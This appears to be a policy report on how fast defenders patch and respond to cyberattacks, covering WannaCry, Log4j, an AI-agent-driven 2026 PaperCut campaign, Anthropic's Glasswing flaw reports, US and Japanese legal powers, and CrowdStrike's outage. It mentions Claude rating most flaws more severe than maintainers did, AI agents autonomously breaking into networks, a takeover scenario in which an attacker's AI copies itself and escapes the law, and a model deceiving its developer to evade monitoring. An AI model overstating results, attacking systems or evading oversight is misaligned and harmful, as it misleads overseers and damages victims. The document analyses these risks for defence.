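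MalwareTech stopped the WannaCry worm within hours of the outbreak. He noticed that its code tried to contact a web address that nobody owned, and bought the address for about $10, hoping to count infections. The attackers had programmed the worm to stop if the address answered, so most new copies did nothing. This fix required no action from the victims, but it did not restore files that the worm had already encrypted. It also relied on a mistake by the attackers, so it is poor evidence that defenders can usually do the same. Six weeks later another worm, NotPetya, used the same Windows flaw together with stolen passwords. It had no web address that would stop it, and the White House put the damage at $10 billion.

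The flaw in Log4j, which became public on 9 December 2021, was difficult to repair. Log4j is a free component, maintained by volunteers, that other programs use to record what they do. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a particular line of text, sometimes just by typing it into a login box. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba had reported the flaw on 24 November, and the internet company Cloudflare later found traces of attacks from 1 December. The maintainers released a patch by 10 December, but it was incomplete, and they needed several more releases that month.

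Most organisations had never knowingly installed Log4j, because it came inside other products. Google's researchers found more than 35,000 affected packages in the main public library of Java code, and in over 80% of them the flaw was at least two layers deep. A company therefore had to wait for a fix from its supplier, who might be waiting for another supplier. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel set up by the US government, reported in July 2022 that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. It also found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, and knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw. The response may have prevented such attacks, or attackers may have had easier options.

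### When attackers come first

WannaCry's victims had nearly two months to install the patch. Mandiant's figures suggest that having that much time is now unusual. Kutscher puts the mean time to exploit in 2025 at an estimated minus seven days, so on average attackers were using a flaw a week before its patch came out. Wenger gives Cisco figures for the time from a flaw becoming public to its exploitation, which fell from about 63 days in 2018 to five in 2023 and is now less than a day in many cases.

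Prompt patching can still prevent attacks when the average time from patch to exploitation is negative. If attackers use one flaw 30 days before its patch and another 16 days after, the mean is minus seven days, yet a customer who patched promptly would have been safe from the later attack. The average also covers only flaws that attackers used, not the much larger number they ignored. In 2025, attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated, more than by any other route. Faster patching would have done little about the other 68%, many of which began with a fraudulent phone call or a previous break-in.

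Axelrod and Iliev's model gives a reason to hold back a secret method, but that reason disappears once a patch has revealed the flaw to everyone. Someone was exploiting PaperCut's software before the first warning, and a much larger campaign followed the patch. GreyNoise (2026), a company that studies attackers by luring them to machines it controls, reconstructed that campaign almost minute by minute. All times are in Coordinated Universal Time.

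| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August, 16:10 | PaperCut issues its first emergency patch |
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker starts work, downloading PaperCut's warning and copies of the software from before and after the patch |
| 31 August, 15:54 | AI agents compare the versions and develop ways to exploit the difference |
| 31 August, 18:39 | They break into a real victim, in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | They have full control of that victim's network |
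| 1 September, 08:22 | PaperCut issues its third emergency patch |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The main campaign starts, with 11 organisations compromised in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |

The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, started with an empty folder and compromised a victim in just under four hours. The campaign used hundreds of AI agents, running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek inside Codex, OpenAI's program for coding agents. It compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

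Customers had more than four days between the first emergency patch and the main campaign, but those days included a weekend. In England, Monday 31 August was also a public holiday, so a school that kept normal office hours had one working day to act. The UK had 59 compromised installations, second only to the United States with 98. Almost half of the compromised installations were in education, though GreyNoise thinks this mostly reflects who buys the software.

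The attacker gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations. This suggests that breaking into a print server is much easier than taking over the whole network, though GreyNoise attributes much of the shortfall to the attacker, who did not immediately follow up on every break-in. A more diligent attacker would probably have done considerably better with the same tools. Where the agents took full control, they needed between 5 and 144 minutes. They also collected passwords or other login details from 280 installations, which the attacker or a buyer could use later.

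Basic precautions still worked. In at least one case, a Cloudflare firewall, which filters traffic before it reaches a server, stopped the attack. From the start, PaperCut had told customers to block access to their servers from the public internet, which takes minutes and needs no patch. By 10 September, most customers had done this or installed a patch, and new break-ins had slowed considerably.

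A patch does not remove attackers who have already entered a server. PaperCut advised customers whose servers had been breached to wipe the server, rebuild it and restore a backup from before the break-in. For these customers, the time to a working remedy included those steps and finding out whether attackers had got in.

### More flaws than people can fix

AI also helps defenders find flaws, and they now find them much faster than they repair them. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for weaknesses. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and publishes running totals. Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for 2 November:

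| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patch released | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything.

VulnCheck's critical review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 fixed flaws. Maintainers had received another 4,866 that Anthropic had not marked as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). KIberblick's German analysis, *Glasswing* (2026), explains that VulnCheck used the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list, while the figure of 629 includes every patch that maintainers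 have released, whether or not they answered the report. KIberblick adds that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain its sharp tone.

Maintainers have fixed about one in 23 reported flaws by VulnCheck's count, and about one in eight by Anthropic's. Between early September and early November, VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes. Anthropic's own count rose by 208, from the 421 patched flaws it was reporting in September, as recorded in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). By either count, flaws were reported much faster than they were fixed, and the number reported but not marked as fixed rose from 2,096 to 4,866 over the same two months.

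People slow the process at several steps. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step" and says it has confirmed flaws it lacks the capacity to report. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that by May some maintainers had asked the company to slow down, because a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch.

Mistaken reports also take up maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports by early November. He rejected 19 as not being security flaws and rated the other six as minor. Claude also overstates severity. In September's data, it rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high, while maintainers gave only 51.3% of the same flaws those ratings. When nearly every flaw is rated serious, the ratings do little to help volunteers decide which reports to open first.

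More checking before reporting seems to help. KIberblick runs its own small AI search, which has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects after verifying each one, and says maintainers have fixed 80% of them. That rate is much better, but the search is much smaller and the figures are self-reported.

Companies with paid engineers have also coped better. According to Techzine, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found in a single version of Firefox. Anthropic says Oracle is finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, and that one release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. The public list omits fixes like these, which Glasswing's partners make in their own products, so it understates what the project has achieved.

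More patches also mean more work for everyone who has to install them. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, October 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws that month, more than in any full year before 2026. Anthropic warns that its count of released patches does not show how many people have installed them.

The backlog has caused little visible damage so far. VulnCheck attributes 442 publicly recorded flaws to Anthropic's work and knows of two that attackers have used. That is reassuring, but it could simply mean that defenders found these flaws first. Several thousand others have not been fixed, and attackers may eventually get models that can find them too.

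### Fixing the dangerous few first

The share of recorded security flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, even though researchers had recorded more than 100,000 new flaws in 2026 by mid-November, according to VulnCheck figures in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026).

Suppose a school's software contains 500 of the year's flaws, and its only technician needs half an hour to patch each one. Patching them all would take 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work. If the 1.4% share holds for the school's software, attackers will use only seven of the flaws, which the technician could patch in an afternoon. This is a good reason not to treat every late patch as negligence, but it is hard to know which seven to patch before attackers use them.

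The US government tries to help by publishing a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. In a directive of 10 June 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (2026), told federal civilian agencies to fix the riskiest flaws quickly and postpone the rest. Agencies must ask four questions:

- Can anyone reach the affected system from the internet?
- Is the flaw on the list?
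- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- How much control of the system would the attacker gain?

If the answers all point to the highest risk, the agency has three days to repair the system and must check whether someone has already broken in. Earlier deadlines averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on 'highest risk' vulnerabilities* (2026). Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said that at one agency only 1% of flaws would need repair within three days, while more than 60% could wait for the next system update. He thought agencies could meet the new deadline, which is why CISA chose three days rather than 24 hours.

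Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list, said he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" and points out that the directive does not address flaws that have no patch. This is a serious omission, since the mean time to exploit is minus seven days. Flaws also join the list only after attackers have used them, so the list cannot protect the first victims.

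Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new timelines, so there is no record yet of how well they do. Their cloud suppliers face matching rules from the same day, under a notice from FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use. CISA can already set short deadlines in urgent cases. *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on Tuesday 27 October, describes flaws that could let hackers take over government web servers without a password.

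The earlier record gives some reason for doubt. CISA's previous directive, from 2021, made agencies report their progress but did not penalise them for missing deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. When the Log4j flaw appeared, CISA gave agencies until 23 December 2021 to fix or disconnect affected systems that were open to the internet. In February 2022, hackers working for Iran's government used the flaw to enter a federal agency through a server that still lacked the patch. CISA did not notice signs of the intrusion until April. This case doesn't show how other agencies performed, but it does show that one agency's delay can be enough to let attackers in.

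Organisations generally fall short of the new federal standard. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which found that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fully repair a flaw rose to 43 days. Attackers are known to have used these flaws, and the US government has publicly told people to fix them, so uncertainty about which flaws matter cannot be the main explanation for the delays.

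### Old systems and few staff

Much of the delay comes from organisations doing roughly what their budgets allow. A school buying a print server is unlikely to be thinking about security. Its technician may also look after the telephones, and may put off a patch because breaking logins in the first week of term causes immediate trouble, while most unpatched servers go most weeks without being compromised. Universities have more staff but less control over what people install. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, from a security centre at the University of Texas, says that academics and departments often set up servers with default settings and without telling the central computing staff, who then cannot patch them.

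The Texas centre also describes an attack that fits Murphy and Stone's warning about small organisations. An AI agent chose its targets indiscriminately and did hundreds of hours of research on them in minutes.

Some of these organisations also run physical equipment. Eurasia Review reports that attackers got into the refrigeration controllers of about 700 French supermarkets in October 2026, and of more than 100 sites in at least ten other European countries in early November. They set some controllers to extreme temperatures and spoiled the food. Nobody has shown that AI was involved, or confirmed how the attackers got in. France's national cyber response agency told the supermarkets to disconnect the controllers from the public internet, which they could do without waiting for a patch.

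Temporary restrictions like this are probably the best option for organisations that cannot patch quickly. Eurasia Review recommends approving them in advance, so that staff know who may cut off remote access and which services must keep running. This would have worked well for PaperCut's customers, since most people can manage without remote access to a print server for two weeks, but it would work less well for a water company whose engineers operate the pumps remotely at night. Someone also has to be at work when the warning arrives, unless a rule is already in place to apply the restrictions automatically.

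### Replacing cryptography

Even rich, well-run organisations take years to repair some weaknesses. Most encryption on the internet has long relied on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. The US standards agency NIST published replacements in 2024, after an eight-year selection process. Two of the main ones, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

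On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography by an internal Claude model. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, so the work grows much more slowly with problem size than cryptographers would want. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of experts, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve, and it advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards. On 3 December, NIST said in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it remained confident in those standards.

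Experts took only days to assess a difficult new result and tell people what to do. If they had found that the standards were broken, replacing them would have taken far longer. Encryption is built into browsers, bank cards, cars and satellites, and two machines can switch to a new method only if both support it. In 2005, cryptographers found a serious weakness in SHA-1, a method for checking that data is unaltered. The main browsers took until 2017 to stop trusting website certificates that used it. NIST's 2024 draft timetable for phasing out encryption that quantum computers could break runs to 2035.

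That timetable may be too slow. US officials urged a faster switch in the week of the lattice papers because of separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). However, the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

The harm can also begin long before anyone can break the encryption, because spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as a simple rule. If data must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the encryption takes *y* years, and a machine able to break it arrives in *z* years, some secrets will leak if

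*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a ministry's messages must stay secret for ten years, it needs nine years to replace its encryption, and a machine that can break the old encryption arrives in 15 years. The ministry will finish six years before the machine arrives. But any message it sends with the old encryption in the last four years of the changeover will become readable before its ten years are up, and the new encryption will not protect copies that spies have already made.

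## What the law allows defenders to do

When an owner leaves an infected machine unrepaired, other people may know how to fix it but usually have no legal right to do so. Some people who study AI risk conclude from this that defenders with aligned AI would be at a lasting disadvantage, because their AI would have to respect property, borders and court procedure while an attacker's AI would not.

### Whether aligned AI must obey the law

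The argument is that the legitimate operators of aligned AI are companies and public bodies that answer to the courts, so they will keep it within the law. An attacker's AI can copy itself onto any server it can break into, spend stolen money and trick people into helping it. If these freedoms let the attacker win in even one field where winning is enough for a takeover, such as biological weapons, strong defences in every other field will not prevent the takeover.

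Someone might also gain power without breaking any law until the last moment, for instance by buying companies and winning government contracts. An AI that works for the police and can act only against crimes would have no grounds to intervene until it was too late. A legislature could ban the conduct, but that usually takes months or years.

The argument relies on too strong a link between alignment and legality. Unless its developer has trained it to refuse, an aligned AI will break the law if its operators tell it to. Fear of prosecution, lawsuits and public anger restrains the operators, but people facing a disaster sometimes accept those risks. In February 2020, researchers in Seattle had swabs from a flu study but no official approval to test them for the new coronavirus. They began testing anyway on the 25th and soon found the virus in a local teenager who had not travelled, a sign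 that it was already spreading there. Officials told them to stop testing.

Breaking the law also hinders attackers. A criminal group has to hide its identity, launder its money and keep replacing servers that the police seize, all of which takes time and leaves evidence. A hostile state's hackers are much freer, since their own police will not arrest them.

Defenders can legally do most of what they need to do. A company may patch or unplug its own server, and MalwareTech stopped the WannaCry worm by buying a web address. The law restricts defenders mainly when they have to act on a machine whose owner hasn't agreed to it. That owner may be a victim who doesn't answer emails, a company in another country, or the attacker.

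Contracts can restrict defenders too, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over how it could use Claude.

### A firm's own network and everyone else's

The main American law on hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023) explains that the act prohibits people from entering computers, damaging them or taking information from them without authorisation, and that it allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. The act has no exception for victims who strike back. A company that traces its stolen files to a server is not allowed to break in and delete them, and the server may well belong to another victim.

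Members of Congress have proposed bills to allow "hacking back". In March 2026, the White House promised in a cyber strategy to "unleash the private sector". But IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026) points out that a strategy document cannot amend a criminal statute.

A company has far more freedom on its own network. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows it to monitor its systems and use "defensive measures" against threats. The U.S. Code (2020) definition excludes any measure that destroys, disables or substantially harms someone else's system, or gives unauthorised access to it, unless the owner has consented. A bank may therefore block an attacker's address and wipe its own infected laptops, or hire a security firm to do both, but it may not take the attacker's server offline.

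Large companies can sometimes do more by getting a court order. Since at least 2011, Microsoft has used lawsuits to take control of web addresses that criminals use to direct networks of infected computers. A judge can grant such an order without warning the criminals first. In 2013, Microsoft used this method against a network called Citadel and seized about 4,000 addresses. The seizure was legal, but it disrupted other defenders' work. The Swiss security project abuse.ch complained that researchers had already taken over roughly a quarter of the addresses to find and warn victims.

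The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 12 August, opened another route by setting up a programme in which vetted American companies may spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt their computers on the government's behalf. A director from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security must both review each operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. They may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone. A company that finds it has entered an American's computer by mistake must stop and report it. If a company discovers an imminent attack on critical infrastructure, it must tell the government immediately, but the discovery does not authorise it to act alone.

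The memorandum excludes groups that belong to a foreign government. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that telling criminals from state hackers could take months, by which time the chance to act may have passed. The memorandum partly addresses this by treating a group as independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. That should save time, but it makes a company more likely to attack a foreign state's hackers by accident.

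Companies have their own reasons to hesitate. The programme does not protect them from civil lawsuits if an operation damages a bystander's computers (Mondaq, *License To Hack?*, 2026). The memorandum gave officials 60 days, until 11 October, to write the operating procedures. DiMolfetta's *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (2026) reported on 15 October that payment and legal protection for the companies were still unresolved. It is therefore too early to say whether approvals will take hours or months.

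### Warrants, soldiers and machines abroad

American police generally need a warrant to search or alter a private computer, unless the owner consents or an emergency leaves no time to ask a judge. A warrant used to cover only the judge's district, which was a serious obstacle when a worm had victims in most of the country's 94 districts. Since December 2016, one judge has been able to authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more districts.

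The armed forces operate under a different part of federal law. US Cyber Command may disrupt an enemy's server abroad, but it cannot ordinarily clean an infected hospital server in Ohio on its own authority, because the law restricts using soldiers for domestic policing. In 2018, Congress authorised military action in foreign networks against an "active, systematic, and ongoing" campaign of cyber attacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. This authorisation does not cover attacks by an unidentified terrorist group.

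Police have the most trouble with computers in other countries. An American warrant does not normally permit a search of a computer abroad, and entering one may break the other country's law, so police usually ask that country's authorities for help. A review group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. A 2018 law lets American investigators demand data that American companies store abroad. This helps them read a suspect's email but does not help them disinfect a foreign machine. If an attacker rents servers in five countries, police may need to send a separate request to each country, although the attacker can use all the servers within minutes.

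Japan has gone further than the United States in letting officials act before an attack does damage. Under legislation passed in May 2025 and in force since 1 October 2026, police and the Self-Defence Forces may enter a hostile server and neutralise it, according to The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats*. The police handle most attacks, and the military joins them in cases that threaten national security. An independent commission led by a former senior judge gives final permission, but in an emergency officials may act first and notify it afterwards. If the server is abroad, they must consult the foreign minister.

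A standing commission can probably decide faster than a court that has never seen such a case. But Japan Press Weekly, a left-wing critic of the law, objects that police can now enter servers without a court warrant, and it expects more surveillance of citizens.

The new system also took a long time to set up. Japan had to amend 18 existing laws, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House*. According to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), the government's new powers to collect and use communications data, which it needs to find hostile servers, start only on 23 November 2027. That is two and a half years after parliament passed the legislation.

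### How the FBI cleaned other people's servers

In early 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email program that many organisations run on their own servers. They left web shells, small programs that let them keep sending commands to the servers over the internet. Most of the dates below come from the Justice Department (2021).

| Date in 2021 | Days since disclosure | Event |
|---|---|---|
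| January and February | | Hackers break into Exchange servers and install web shells |
| 2 March | 0 | Microsoft discloses the flaws and issues patches |
| Early March | | More hacking groups begin using the flaws |
| 10 March | 8 | The FBI and CISA publish joint advice |
| 31 March | 29 | Hundreds of web shells remain on American servers |
| 9 April | 38 | A federal judge in Texas approves the FBI's warrant |
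| 13 April | 42 | The Justice Department announces that the FBI has removed one group's remaining web shells |

The FBI sent a command through each of the hackers' back doors, called web shells. The command copied the web shell as evidence and then made the server delete it. It identified the shell by its exact location, so the server deleted nothing else. According to TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers*, the FBI did this without telling the servers' owners or getting their consent. Afterwards, it tried to email them or asked their internet providers to pass on the message.

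The operation was a success. One warrant covered hundreds of machines across the country, which would have been much harder under the pre-2016 rules, and the hackers lost a way into organisations that had failed for weeks to remove it. But the FBI did not look for anything else the hackers had installed, and it did not patch the servers, so another intruder could have used the same flaws to break into a cleaned server the next day.

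The court caused little of the six-week delay. The judge approved the warrant the day the FBI applied, and the FBI finished within four days. For most of the other 38 days, the government was giving owners time to clean their own servers, which thousands did. The FBI presumably also needed some of that time to identify the remaining machines and test its command. The government might have struggled to justify entering private servers in the first week, when their owners had barely heard of the problem. So the law probably slowed the response mainly by making officials wait until they had a strong case.

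The hackers could have done a lot of harm in 42 days. In the PaperCut campaign of 2026, AI agents that took over a victim's whole network did so in less than two and a half hours.

### Sharing warnings and reporting incidents

Companies that discover an attack can warn others, but their lawyers may worry about lawsuits, as Mandia told Congress after the SolarWinds intrusion. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to remove this worry. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), by Wiley Rein, a law firm whose clients benefit from the act, lists its protections, which include an exemption from competition law and confidential treatment of business information given to the government. It also credits the act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telephone networks. American investigators passed information about that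 campaign to 80 other countries.

Congress wrote the act to expire after ten years and has struggled to renew it. The protections lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). In February, Congress restored them retroactively, but a company deciding whether to send a warning during the gap could not have known it would. The latest extension runs only to 11 December 2026, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports, although the House of Representatives has passed a bill that would extend the act through 2035. Industry groups say that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and patch flaws, depends on the act.

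Other laws require reporting. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

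Such reports can help protect the next victim. If one company reports that criminals have found a way around its safeguards, the government can warn the company's competitors. The length of the reporting deadline matters because an outbreak that doubles every three days doubles once in 72 hours but grows 32-fold in 15 days.

However, the clock starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a reporting deadline does not speed up detection. A company that took 393 days to find the BRICKSTORM spies, the average in that campaign, could report them on day 396 and still meet a 72-hour deadline. A duty to report also would not have helped with the odd SolarWinds traffic that the Justice Department saw in 2020, because the department did not know it was an incident.

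SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require that harm has already occurred. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, which is a sign of misalignment rather than misuse. A developer that catches a customer halfway through designing a biological weapon may therefore have no duty under this law to report it, though the developer could still call the police.

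Somebody also has to read the reports and work out how they are related. Recorded Future, a security company, expects this to be the main constraint on Japan's new system, which requires operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks.

### What defenders gain from acting legally

The police can seize a server, arrest its owner and order a hosting company to hand over a suspect's records. Governments can raise billions of dollars for a response without hiding where the money came from. Microsoft can change the software on hundreds of millions of computers because their owners have agreed to it, whereas an attacker has to break into each one or trick somebody into giving access. A defender who regularly broke the law would risk losing this cooperation.

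Legal cooperation can also work across borders. In January 2021, police forces from eight countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a program that criminals had installed on more than a million computers. German police then used those servers to send the infected machines an update that would remove Emotet on 25 April. Like the Exchange operation, this repaired machines without their owners' help, but the police delayed the removal by three months, partly to give owners time to look for other infections.

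Emergency law can shorten some delays. When someone's life is in danger, American email companies may give the police a customer's messages without a warrant. Senior officials can start certain emergency wiretaps immediately and apply for a court order within 48 hours. In a health emergency, the government can shield vaccine makers from most lawsuits and authorise a product before it has full approval. Moderna applied for authorisation of its COVID-19 vaccine on 30 November 2020 and received it 18 days later.

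Emergency rules can also slow a response. After the US government declared on 4 February 2020 that COVID-19 justified emergency authorisation of tests, hospital laboratories needed that authorisation before using tests they had developed themselves. The government's own test kits were faulty, but the regulator did not relax its rule until 29 February, so for 25 days the emergency procedure held back laboratories that were ready to help.

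### Permission in advance

Preauthorisation lets lawyers and judges do their work before an attack. Many companies already allow their security software to cut an infected laptop off the network without asking anyone. An internet provider could state in its contracts that it will disconnect any server attacking others. Congress could allow the FBI to remove a known back door from a computer if the owner has not dealt with it within a week of a public warning.

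Under that last rule, the FBI could have started cleaning Exchange servers on 9 March 2021, five weeks before it finished. But many owners were still removing web shells themselves then, so the FBI would have had to enter thousands of machines instead of hundreds, with less time to test its command and a greater risk of breaking somebody's email.

A permission also has to be specific enough for people to know what they are agreeing to, so it may not cover an attack that nobody foresaw. Permission to delete one particular file would help little against the adaptive worm that Guan and colleagues tested. Permission to block a machine's traffic for up to 24 hours would cover many more attacks, and a person could reverse a mistaken block. It would be sensible to give automatic systems broad permission for temporary measures like this but require human approval before they delete anything or enter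 another country's computers.

The August memorandum names in advance the officials who can approve an operation, which should save time, but they must still approve each operation in writing. A company with an AI that can act in seconds would therefore have to wait for two people to read a document.

### Why defenders need limits

Officials may abuse a power to enter private computers. A federal court opinion released in 2023 found that the FBI had improperly searched a database of intercepted communications more than 278,000 times, including for information on protesters and on 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. A government that could enter any computer to remove malicious code could also read its opponents' email or plant evidence against them, and AI would let it do this to millions of people at once. A warrant requirement forces officials to justify themselves to a judge who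 can refuse. Removing it to stop terrorists would also remove a check on a head of government who wanted to cancel elections.

Counter-attacks can also hit the wrong people. Attackers usually work through computers they have taken over, so the machine sending malicious traffic may belong to a hospital. In 2008, the US military shut down a website that extremists were using to plan attacks in Iraq. The Washington Post reported two years later that the operation had accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas. If an accident like this affects a rival country, its leaders may mistake it for an attack and retaliate.

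Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* warns that private companies acting for governments will make this more likely. It notes that China revised its law on mobilising civilians for national defence 16 days after the August memorandum. Such revisions usually take much longer to prepare, so the timing does not show that China was responding to the memorandum. But if both countries allow companies to enter foreign networks, each will find it harder to distinguish a firm chasing criminals from the start of a military operation.

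Even a defender with full permission can do enormous damage by acting quickly when no attack is under way. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Windows computers running its software. The update was meant to help the software recognise new methods of attack, but it made the software look for a 21st value in a list of 20. Because the software ran in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer, and often crashed it again each time it restarted.

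CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimates that by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, more than a hundred times as many as the Slammer worm infected in 2003. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some American emergency call centres lost service. Technicians had to repair many computers by hand, and CrowdStrike needed about ten days to get 99% of the affected machines back online.

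CrowdStrike's customers had agreed to receive these updates automatically, which was a form of preauthorisation. The company sent such updates to everyone at once because they were meant to counter new threats quickly. Even customers who had chosen to delay new versions of the main program received the faulty update immediately. It had passed an automatic check that contained an error. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages and lets customers decide when to install them.

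In November 2026, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, an industry group, likewise recommended careful testing and staged releases. The group accepted in its statement, carried in Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*, that every change carries some risk, as does doing nothing.

If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of those computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. An hour's wait would be far too long against a worm as fast as Slammer, but it would have added almost nothing to the six weeks the FBI took to act on the Exchange servers.

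## How long defenders waited for the AI itself

To respond quickly enough, defenders also need capable AI, and permission to use it, when an attack comes. In 2026 CISA, the agency that helps protect American civilian networks, waited about nine weeks for a model that the National Security Agency (NSA) and dozens of other organisations were already using. Attackers could expect to have something similar within months.

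### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that governments cannot keep a dangerous AI capability from attackers forever. The best models cost more and more to train, but matching any given level of performance gets cheaper. Work that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until officials have to watch everyone with a large plot of land because soil naturally contains traces of it.

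Governments can still use the time before a capability spreads. Toner calls this time the adaptation buffer. It starts when a dangerous capability is first demonstrated or clearly forecast, and ends when the capability is widely available. Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping a new model private for a while, and they can give everyone more warning by testing for dangerous capabilities earlier.

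One way to use the buffer is defender-first access. A developer gives a new model to the people who protect important systems, so they can find and fix weaknesses before everyone else gets anything as good. Toner would like to see the best models built into widely used security software in this way, alongside other measures such as training the companies that run power and water systems and planning how to recover from a large attack. She also warns that the buffer may be too short, for instance if somebody discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

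A head start seems to help the firms that get one. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarizes a study of 13 large American firms that received Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. Compared with 267 Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic excluded, the 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, which is probably the fairer test, the gain was about 40%. However, Anthropic chose the 13 firms itself, and the flaws they disclosed were not necessarily repaired.

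### Who got Mythos, and when

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company gave the model to about 40 organisations through Project Glasswing, the programme that produced the backlog of AI-found flaws, and named only 12 of the organisations.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the announcement | Event |
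|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| Later in April | | The NSA is using the model, and CISA is not |
| Early May | about 30 | Anthropic briefs the technology chiefs of federal agencies |
| About 10 June | 64 | CISA gets full access |
| 13–14 June | 67–68 | New export controls block two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| Later in June | | Parts of the NSA lose access to Mythos 5 |
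| About 1 July | 85 | The worldwide shutdown of Fable 5 ends |
| 6 July | 90 | Reuters reports that CISA is auditing government code with Mythos |

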